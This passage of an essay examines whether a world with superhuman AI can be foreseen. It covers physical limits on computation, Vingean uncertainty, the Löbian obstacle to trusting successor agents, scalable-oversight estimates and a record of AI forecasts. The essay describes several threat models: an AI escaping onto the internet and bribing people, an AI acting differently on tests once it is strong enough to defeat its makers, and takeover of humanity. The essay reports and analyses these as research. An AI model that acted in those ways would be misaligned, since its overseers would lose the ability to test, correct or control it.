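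By the same numbers, controlling the ball is easier than predicting its path. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet can nudge it between bounces. One bounce increases the error to about half a millimetre, and the magnet then brings it back to a tenth. This can continue for as long as the equipment has power. The camera's error is a million times the width of an atom, yet the system can control the ball beyond the 12-bounce limit because it only has to predict one bounce at a time.

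Chaos therefore limits a superhuman mind mainly where it can watch but not intervene, or can intervene only rarely. As a reply in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out, a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting what is unpredictable. Successful control would also change what people can foresee. If superhuman minds managed the weather, a forecast of rain in Paris next month would depend less on physics and more on what those minds wanted.

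### A wave of colonisation

In 1998 Bostrom predicted, with reasonable confidence, that the first superhuman mind would start a spherical wave of colonisation that would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Physics sets the maximum speed of such a wave and part of its price. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, a little more than the world's power stations now produce in an hour. A rich civilisation could afford this for small probes. The rest of the prediction depends on assumptions about minds and machines:

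1. The mind wants something that more matter, energy or space would help it to get.
2. It can build probes that survive the journey, slow down at the other end and make more probes from what they find.
3. It is willing to wait. At half the speed of light, a probe needs more than eight years to reach the nearest star, which would seem like eight million years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.
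4. It trusts its colonies or doesn't care what they do. Signals would take years to reach them, so it couldn't govern them closely, and they might become rivals.
5. Nobody stops it, on Earth or elsewhere.

The first assumption is fairly plausible, for the reasons Bostrom later gave for expecting minds with very different goals to seek resources. The third and fourth are less secure. If many independent minds have the means to expand, the prediction requires only that one of them be patient and unworried about rivals. If a single mind controls everything, the prediction depends on that mind's character, which we can't infer from physics.

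The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave of colonisation moving at half the speed of light could cross it in about 200,000 years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, yet we see no sign that anyone has colonised it. This puzzle is known as Fermi's paradox. Vinge had suggested that civilisations past their own Singularity might be so strange that we have no way to interact with them, in which case they could be all around us without our noticing. Bostrom rejected the suggestion because he expected such civilisations to spread visibly.

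Vinge's suggestion is hard to test, because the sky would look empty whether it was true or false. But strange minds would still obey thermodynamics. If they used most of a galaxy's starlight, they would normally have to give off that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect whatever the minds were thinking. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that, of about 100,000 galaxies they searched, none appeared to be turning more than 85% of its starlight into such heat. This counts against very large and wasteful civilisations in those galaxies, but not against small ones or ones that compute without erasing much information.

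The lack of any sign of other civilisations counts against Bostrom's prediction only if civilisations like ours are common. If we are the first in our part of the universe, the wave he predicts could still start here. Vinge had his own explanation for Fermi's paradox, but in his 1998 replies he wrote that the paradox would be better explained if intelligence tends to destroy itself.

### What the limits leave open

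Nielsen's limits refute the claim that people can know nothing about a world with superhuman minds, but they help much less in judging which physically possible futures are likely. Superhuman minds could look after humans, ignore them or kill them without breaking any law of physics. The fact that a kilogram of matter can't perform more than 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second gives us no reason to think one of these outcomes more likely than another.

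Many of the limits are also too remote to affect plans. Computers a trillion times faster than ours would still be far below Lloyd's figure. Signal delay and chaos are more useful because people already face them. Financial firms have built chains of microwave towers between Chicago and the New York area to save a few milliseconds, since signals travel faster through air than through optical fibre.

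Physics may also be incomplete. Lloyd pointed out that calculating his computer's exact memory would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists still lack. In his reply to Benford, Vinge wrote more generally that some apparently immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part".

Scientists have misjudged physical limits before. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun had almost certainly lit the Earth for less than 500 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it burning longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and it runs on nuclear fusion, which Thomson didn't know about. In the 1950s von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off at least the heat that Landauer later assigned to erasure. Lloyd recounted that this was wrong, because only operations that lose information must give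 off that heat.

In both cases the general laws still held. Energy is conserved in the Sun, and a reversible computer obeys thermodynamics. Thomson wrongly assumed that he knew every source of energy, and von Neumann applied a minimum energy requirement too widely. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superhuman mind might refine our physics but would very probably not overturn known laws. This seems reasonable for thoroughly tested laws, such as the ban on faster-than-light signals. It is riskier to rely on a limit that assumes we have thought of every mechanism.

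Nielsen conceded that his constraints were arguably not very interesting. He wasn't sure people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve. He wrote that twentieth-century science had shown how hard such forecasts are even for our own society, and that a world with superhuman minds would be incredibly different. He also warned that people can understand something without being able to predict it. Historians can explain fairly well why the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but very few experts predicted it.

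## How alignment research took up the idea

In the 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky believed at least as firmly as Vinge did that a world with superhuman intelligence could not be foreseen. At seventeen, in a mailing-list message titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), he announced an essay meant to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also offered an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. In a 2025 book, he and a co-author predicted what superhuman AI would do to humanity and asked the world not to build it.

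In between, he and other alignment researchers replaced Vinge's claim with a narrower one. They held that people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, but can sometimes predict what it will achieve.

### Yudkowsky's change of view

Part of the later view appears in a December 1996 exchange between Yudkowsky and an opponent, who held that people understand a thing only as far as they can predict what it will do. The opponent also held that nobody really understands a computer, since otherwise we wouldn't need one for arithmetic. Yudkowsky answered that his opponent used "understand" to mean what Yudkowsky called "visualize". As Yudkowsky used the words, a person can know how a machine works without being able to say what answer it will give.

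In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) still held that superhuman minds were beyond us, and described two barriers to understanding them. One, the "complexity barrier", was his answer to Sullivan, who had argued that a person with enough paper could follow any computation. Yudkowsky imagined a process so complicated that no machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could produce its output. He put the number of connections in a human brain at 10¹⁴, and concluded that a brain could carry out the steps but never hold a picture of what the whole process was doing. The comparison is crude, since a brain might still hold a good summary. Yudkowsky doubted that the Singularity would involve anything so large. He thought it more likely that a fairly short program could have too many interacting parts for a human to grasp together.

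The "simplicity barrier" concerns how people imagine the future. They usually start with the present and change a few things, much as programmers revise old code because they lack the patience to rewrite it from scratch. A superhuman mind could start from nothing. Yudkowsky therefore said that anyone who expects some part of human life to survive must be able to justify it to a mind with no human assumptions.

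People could predict the result despite both barriers if they knew what the mind wanted. But Yudkowsky thought they couldn't know that either. In 1998 he believed that moral questions have true answers, that a superhuman mind would probably find them, and that any arbitrary goals its programmers had given it would collapse along the way. He had no idea what the true answers were. He wrote that the outcome for humans depended on whether such minds would still need more resources, whether they would value people, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed our atoms and didn't value us, "we're dead." He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said they changed monthly. That September he told the Extropians list that his conception of the Singularity, like Vinge's, "has unknowability".

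Within a few years he had given up the idea that intelligence leads a mind to the right goals. He came to think that a superhuman mind could have almost any goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis) and would try to keep it. This view was much more alarming, but it made prediction easier. Knowing a chess player's skill helps a great deal in predicting the result, but only if she wants to win and won't discover halfway through the game that the true purpose of chess is to lose.

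Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their moves apart. In any position, he would guess that either man would play the best move he himself could find. His belief changed only his forecast of who would win.

His other example was a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He doesn't know which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will end up at the airport. We usually predict by working forwards from the present, as astronomers do with the planets. To predict the arrival at the airport, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads, but he doesn't need to know where in the city the journey starts.

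### High confidence in the result, low confidence in the move

Yudkowsky and other contributors named these ideas on Arbital in 2015 and 2016. Vinge's Principle says that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict a more intelligent one's exact moves. If you knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Vingean uncertainty is the resulting state of mind. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident of its next action and more confident of the final outcome. Arbital therefore rejects strong unknowability, the claim that "we are epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than our own.

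The Elo rating system in chess quantifies this. A player rated *D* points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The stronger player should score about 0.76 a game with a gap of 200 points, about 0.91 with 400 points, and 0.99 with 800 points, which is roughly the gap between a world champion and a good club player.

If you guess each of the champion's moves correctly half the time, your chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if you were right nine times in ten, you would predict the whole game only about once in 68 attempts. You can therefore be nearly certain of the result even though you almost certainly won't foresee every move that leads to it.

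In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a program called Maia to predict the moves of ordinary human chess players. At its best it was right slightly more than half the time, so one half is a realistic figure for how many of a player's moves can be predicted. But these players were amateurs, many of them far weaker than a good chess program, so a player's moves can be hard to predict even if she is no better than you. Vingean uncertainty is unusual because you are confident of the result even though you can't predict the moves.

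This confidence doesn't come from beliefs about the individual moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and someone builds RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On any given turn, you have the same expectations about which move each program will make. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue, which will sooner or later give away its queen by making a bad move that you thought Deep Blue had a 2% chance of making.

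You should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, and your prospects are worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Arbital attributes this difference to the limits of your own calculation. If you could work out every line to the end, you would know what each move led to and would not need to infer anything from Deep Blue's choice.

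Readers objected that this was nothing special. In *Seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a later discussion of the 2008 post, one pointed out that coin tosses are also predictable in total but not one by one, and a coin isn't intelligent. RandomBlue helps to answer this. You can work out the likely total from the probabilities for single tosses alone, but you can't predict that Deep Blue will win from your probabilities for its moves unless you also know that it is trying to win.

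A thermostat is a better counterexample. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* noted that if he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on. He thought all control systems worked this way, including drivers and chess champions. He seems right that the pattern requires very little intelligence. But a thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so if somebody opens every window in January, the room will get cold. A person who wanted to stay warm could shut the windows or go next door. When an agent has more ways of reaching its goal, we can predict that it will succeed despite more obstacles, but it is harder to predict which way it will choose.

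### Where the forecast fails

A forecast of this kind requires a known goal and a domain with room for better play. Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, and anyone who has learned the basic strategy can force a draw. A superhuman opponent can't do better than a draw against such a player, so its superiority gives you no reason to expect it to win. Its moves aren't mysterious either, because you can list all the good ones yourself.

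Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. A domain can be large without being rich. A random fifty-character password has an enormous number of possible values, but every wrong guess is equally useless, so intelligence gives a guesser almost no advantage.

The outcome also depends on who else is trying to affect it. Deep Blue's programmers knew before its 1997 match with Kasparov that it would play to win, but they could hardly be sure that it would succeed. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before, and it won the rematch by only 3½–2½. In a world with several superhuman minds, people might know all of their different goals and still be unable to predict which would be achieved.

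Finally, the forecast that an agent will achieve its goal covers only the outcomes the goal specifies. This hardly matters in chess, where the players care only about winning, drawing or losing. But you can't infer from a friend's determination to get you to the airport that he won't run red lights on the way. Likewise, a confident prediction that a superhuman mind will achieve its goal gives little reassurance about anything its maker forgot to include in that goal.

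### Plans that people would not think of

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, used another term to describe what an agent might do on the way to its goal. He called an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A good chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, but she can contain it in the wider world because she knows it won't physically knock over the pieces.

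An agent can surprise us without being more intelligent than we are, simply by searching where people don't look. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution if the researchers had run it on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

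Yudkowsky was careful about calling even tic-tac-toe a simple domain, because a domain is simple only as long as the agent can't act outside it. He imagined a program that used some of its transistors as a radio, escaped onto the internet, and offered a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

Uncontainability is strong if the agent relies on facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example was a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. She would understand why running river water over the walls would help, but if you showed her a sketch of an air conditioner, she wouldn't expect it to cool anything.

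Someone who can't see why a plan works could presumably learn why, given a few years and a patient teacher. Strong uncontainability is therefore a milder condition than the one Vinge had in mind, in which no explanation would help. It still causes trouble, because someone who must approve a plan within days can't use an explanation that takes years. Researchers could thus keep most of Vinge's practical worry without settling whether any idea is permanently beyond human understanding.

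Well-tested knowledge still limits how much a smarter agent can surprise us. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes an example from Arbital: chemists know the rules of their subject so precisely that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. We know the rules of human psychology much less well, and people who persuade others for a living keep finding new methods.

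### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also claimed to have proved that AI is unpredictable. By this he meant that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a superhuman system will take, even if they know its goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
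2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. Then she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step is doubtful because it assumes that anyone who can match an agent's choices must match its intelligence. A beginner with a second copy of a chess program can run it on the same position with the same settings and often learn the program's move before it plays, without becoming a better player. Arbital avoids this problem by saying that the programmers of a superhuman chess machine can't predict its moves "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof contains no such condition.

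A reader of Arbital asked whether a person could run Deep Blue's program by hand. She could in principle, as with Sullivan's pencil-and-paper simulation. But Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second she would need about 1,100 years to predict one move that took Deep Blue three minutes. The proof therefore also needs a time limit.

An honest agent could tell an observer what it will do. A surgeon's patient can know beforehand which artery the surgeon will repair, though he couldn't have chosen it or repaired it himself. This exception matters for safety because it suggests engineers could try to build agents that announce their actions truthfully or keep to actions people can foresee. Such agents might perform less well, as a chess player would if she had to declare her next five moves.

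Even without these exceptions, the proof refutes only the supposition that a person can predict every decision. She might still predict 999 out of 1,000, though the one she misses might be the reason the other player is a champion. Yampolskiy conceded part of this when he wrote that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

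Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That doesn't follow, because people can prove things about actions they can't predict. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put a million names in alphabetical order without knowing which name will come first. Yampolskiy also cited Rice's theorem, according to which no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But people can still prove the property for a particular program that they wrote with the proof in mind. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues did so for seL4, the core of an operating system. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code behave as the specification requires, assuming that the hardware works. Proving that a general AI is safe would be far harder, since nobody can write the specification for that, but Yampolskiy's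 argument doesn't show that it is impossible.

### Agency as a matter of who is looking

Abram Demski, in *Vingean agency*, suggested that this kind of uncertainty might be part of what makes something an agent. In his example, Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and more. Bob can't predict her actions, so the most useful thing he can know about her is what she wants. He hardly needs a theory of her beliefs, since he has no reason to think she is wrong about anything. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes there is probably cheese on the left.

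Now suppose Bob learns enough about Alice to predict each of her movements. Knowing her goal then doesn't help him, and in Demski's sense she is no longer an agent, although she hasn't changed. In cases between these extremes, each knows some things the other doesn't. Demski thought one might go further and define an agent as anything that looks this way from some point of view. He understood how the ants in his house found food, so they were barely agents to him. But he could save effort by ignoring the details and just expecting them to find it.

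A commenter asked why the disappearance was a problem, since every simplification becomes unnecessary once you can calculate all the details. You can explain why a balloon rises by comparing the densities of two gases or by adding up the motions of all the molecules, and the second explanation doesn't discredit the idea of density. Demski answered that the standard mathematical theory of agents describes them as an all-knowing observer would and so leaves out the observer's uncertainty. He compared this to studying heat without uncertainty about the molecules.

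Dennett had defended a related view since the 1970s, but he resisted the conclusion that agency vanishes. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth. He argued that they would foresee each vibration when a stockbroker places an order, but would miss a real pattern unless they saw that he was buying shares and could have done so by phone, by letter or in many other ways. This seems the safer view for anyone dealing with a dangerous machine, because whether the machine would resist being switched off doesn't depend on how well the person at the switch understands it.

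### Approving a successor

Vinge's Principle creates a practical problem when a less intelligent designer must decide whether to run a more intelligent agent. Soares and Fallenstein worked on this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. They thought people were more likely to build a system that would improve itself or design a better one than to build a superhuman mind directly. In that case, the outcome would depend on how well the first system judged its successors. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an AI general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to check that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general would constantly meet situations nobody had listed and invent strategies nobody had considered.

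An AI system judging a smarter successor must reason about it abstractly, which alignment researchers call Vingean reflection. The system can't work out what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter.

Deep Blue's programmers did this informally. They didn't know what moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply, but they knew that it searched through possible continuations and chose the ones it rated best. From this they could conclude that it was trying to win. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) also described a chess program that decides whether to think for another minute. It can't know in advance what it will think of, because then it would already have thought of it. But it has a reason to continue if it expects its further thoughts to be aimed at winning rather than losing.

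In logic, such a judgement is a statement about all actions at once: "For every action, the successor takes it only if it has established that the action serves the goal." The designer can check this by reading the successor's program, much as one can check a sorting program, without naming any particular action. The successor's actions appear, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "only inside of quantifiers", that is, in the scope of words like "every" and "some".

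### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The designer still has to infer "this is safe" from "the successor has established that this is safe". A well-known result in mathematical logic obstructs this seemingly trivial inference.

Suppose that designer and successor both reason in the same formal system, *T*, which consists of axioms and rules of proof. *T* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. A computer can list its axioms, and they are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. The designer reasons as follows:

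1. The successor takes an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes an action, *T* proves that the action is safe.
3. So if the successor takes an action, the action is safe.

The designer can establish the first two lines by reading the program. The third also requires the principle that whatever *T* proves is true, and the designer can use only *T* to prove that principle.

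In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove "if *T* proves S, then S" only if it already proves S. If *T* could prove this conditional for every statement S, it could prove it for the false statement 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

The designer can still take the third step for one particular action if it finds its own proof that the action is safe. But to do this for every action, it would have to repeat all the successor's work, which a less intelligent designer can't do. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle. In a formal system, an agent reaches a contradiction if it reasons that its successor thinks as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound too.

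One way to avoid this problem is to give the successor a weaker system, which the designer's system can prove sound. The successor must then give its own successor a still weaker one. If each system can prove sound only the one below it, an agent with ten levels of trust can have ten generations of descendants, each with less powerful mathematics than its parent, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make each generation more powerful.

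An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent must make sure that a button eventually gets pressed, and it trusts its successors completely. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's agent will see to the button, so it leaves the job until then. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers at MIRI called this the procrastination paradox.

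### What came of the programme

Fallenstein and Soares surveyed this work in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They proposed that formal models of self-improving agents should respect Vinge's Principle, and pointed out that the usual model, expected utility theory, doesn't. An ideal agent in that theory evaluates every option and takes the best, so it would calculate what its successor would do. They recommended studying agents that act on proofs, because a proof can cover infinitely many actions without examining each one. They thought it unlikely that real systems would rely entirely on formal proof, but defended the approach as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

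Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that much of the Löbian obstacle carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability, so it was not merely a peculiarity of formal logic. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, made more progress. It described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. The reasoner gradually becomes confident that its axioms won't produce a contradiction within any particular number of steps, and it learns to trust its own future estimates. This is close to how mathematicians trust arithmetic, which has served them well for a very long time. But the method is far too slow to run on real problems, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, while an agent about to switch on its successor may have to be right the first time.

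MIRI stopped supporting its team working on these questions in 2024 and turned mostly to public persuasion, but a few people have continued the work. In 2025, James Payor worked through a small result in which an agent proves that a proof of safety will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This stops the argument at its second line, where Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Somebody outside the system must still believe that what it proves is true, as the humans who built it presumably would.

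Demski has worked on the broader question of when one agent should trust another. *We are confused about agency*, a blog post about this branch of research, suggests that several open problems belong under his heading of "understanding trust". These include communication, which concerns our trust in an AI system, and corrigibility, the system's willingness to let people correct it, which concerns its trust in us. The post says the exact connection is confusing.

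Other researchers have started to measure how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues treated supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gave both sides Elo ratings. They then modeled a chain in which a trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and about 10% of the time in a game where the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in computer code. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

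These games test whether a supervisor catches a bad action, which is different from proving that a design will never produce one. They used language models, whose makers don't write them line by line and can't find in them a rule like "it acts only if it has a proof". The makers therefore can't assert the first line of the designer's argument, and they haven't yet got as far as the third, which Löb's theorem blocks.

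### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares brought this style of prediction to a general readership in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divided claims about the future into "easy calls" and "hard calls". People who knew some physics could tell that heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons were possible, and that somebody would probably build them, long before anyone could have said when. Yudkowsky and Soares treated superhuman AI the same way, declining to say when it would arrive or how it would defeat humanity. They told a detailed story about an AI called Sable, but warned that the real events would be different. They considered only the ending an easy call, predicting that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods.

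You can predict that you will lose to a chess champion because you know the champion wants to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that nobody can know what a superhuman AI will want, because developers train a system until it behaves well and don't choose its goals directly. Natural selection likewise shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but nobody watching our ancestors could have predicted that people would invent sucralose and other artificial sweeteners that contain hardly any energy.

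The authors therefore needed a different argument for the ending. They started from Bostrom's point that more resources help with nearly every goal, and added that very few goals are best served by a world with happy, free people in it. They argued that training would be very unlikely to produce one of those few goals by accident. In 1998 Yudkowsky had thought it an open question whether superhuman minds would need our atoms and whether they would value us, but by 2025 he was confident of both answers.

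The difficulty with the words "very few goals" is that we can't learn how likely each goal is by counting the possible goals, just as we can't learn whether a coin is fair by counting the possible sequences of heads and tails. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had made this objection to a related argument in 2024. They observed that the great majority of neural networks that fit a set of training examples would fail on new ones, so counting alone would lead us to expect machine learning never to work. It works because training heavily favours some networks over others, and it might favour some goals in the same way.

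The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book's argument in a short review in September 2025. He thought evolution was a poor guide to AI training, because developers have far more control over the process than natural selection had over human evolution, and can test the result as they go. He also objected that the authors moved too quickly from an AI whose goals are imperfect to one that tries to take over the world. An AI whose goals differed slightly from those of its makers might prefer a guaranteed modest share to a gamble on having everything.

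Yudkowsky and Soares answered the point about testing by arguing that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, and that, like Bostrom's pi calculator, it may behave differently once it is strong enough. This is a serious reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show which goals the AI will have. If MacAskill is right, the ending is itself a hard call, because it depends on which goals training gives the AI.

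## What the forecasting record shows

Vinge expected foresight to fail once superhuman minds existed. Prediction might also get harder before then if machines gradually take over the work that drives progress. Forecasters can already check some of their work on when superhuman intelligence will arrive. They can check almost none of their work on what the world will be like afterwards, because nobody has yet shown that a superhuman mind exists. The accuracy of AI progress forecasts therefore doesn't confirm or refute Vinge's claim about that world.

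### Vinge's dates

In 1993, Vinge made two forecasts of when superhuman intelligence would arrive. He expected it within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023 without it. He also forecast that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

Vinge's abstract is harder to score, because he predicted only that people would have the *means* to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. If somebody succeeds in 2028 by scaling up methods that existed in 2023, a generous judge might count the prediction as correct.

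Vinge has already done better than I. J. Good, who thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. But Vinge's window covers 25 of the 100 years after he wrote. Someone who knew only that the event would happen within those 100 years would have had a 25% chance of picking the right 25-year window, so an arrival in 2029 would be only modest evidence of skill.

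### His symptoms

In 1993 Vinge also listed signs that the Singularity was approaching. He expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". His examples of existing tools were programs for algebra and computer-aided design.

The first half of this forecast has held up well, since AI now does part of the work of AI researchers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating how the AI company Anthropic uses its own models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and human researchers still direct the work. It is still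 unclear whether productive work is becoming limited to an elite.

Vinge also expected technological unemployment, which he said in 1998 had to be persistent, "not just job slots moving to new sectors". This has not happened so far. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement of workers, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That might be an early stage of what Vinge described, or young people might find work in other occupations.

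Vinge also predicted that ideas would spread ever faster and that even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. There is no agreed measure of this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. This is a small piece of evidence against Vinge's prediction, though people can be familiar with an idea without worrying about it.

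The symptom Vinge predicted most successfully was the rise of non-deterministic, biology-like methods for building large systems. He guessed in 1998 that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. In 2012, near the end of that period, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network is a large collection of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, and AlexNet's makers trained it on examples instead of giving it rules. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own *AI 2027* scenario, confirms that the leading systems are still enormous neural networks.

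Vinge even expected people to accept such unpredictable systems where lives depended on them, and driverless taxis that rely on neural networks now carry passengers in several American cities. The resemblance to biology is loose, though, because engineers adjust the networks by calculus. They also still write much of the world's critical software in the conventional way. Vinge's inference that these methods meant the Singularity was probably coming is a separate claim and remains open.

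A less familiar symptom was that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. There is little sign of this yet. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million, which would make no sense if a company could easily replace such people with software.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch's survey is the best test of one-year forecasts. It asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict what AI would be like at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

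| What they predicted | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
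| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was much worse. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

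People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as well as people who expected it later. So we can't use a good record on those predictions to decide whose date for superhuman intelligence to trust.

The boldest public predictions for 2025 failed. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marked as mostly false. *2025 in AI predictions* also recorded a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but no OpenAI model did.

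A longer-range forecast went wrong in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier tournaments. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

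### The expert panel and a model that already existed

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 18 minutes short of the median expert's prediction.

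The experts' estimates were far too low, mostly because they misjudged what AI could already do rather than how much it would improve. The AI Futures Project dates Mythos Preview's internal use at Anthropic to 24 February and its release to 7 April, so the model existed before the survey began.

Another of the panel's forecasts may also prove too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since shortened the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is consistent with the 60% forecast because it came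 before 2040. But spread evenly over fifteen years, that forecast gives each year only a 4% chance.

### AI 2027 against events

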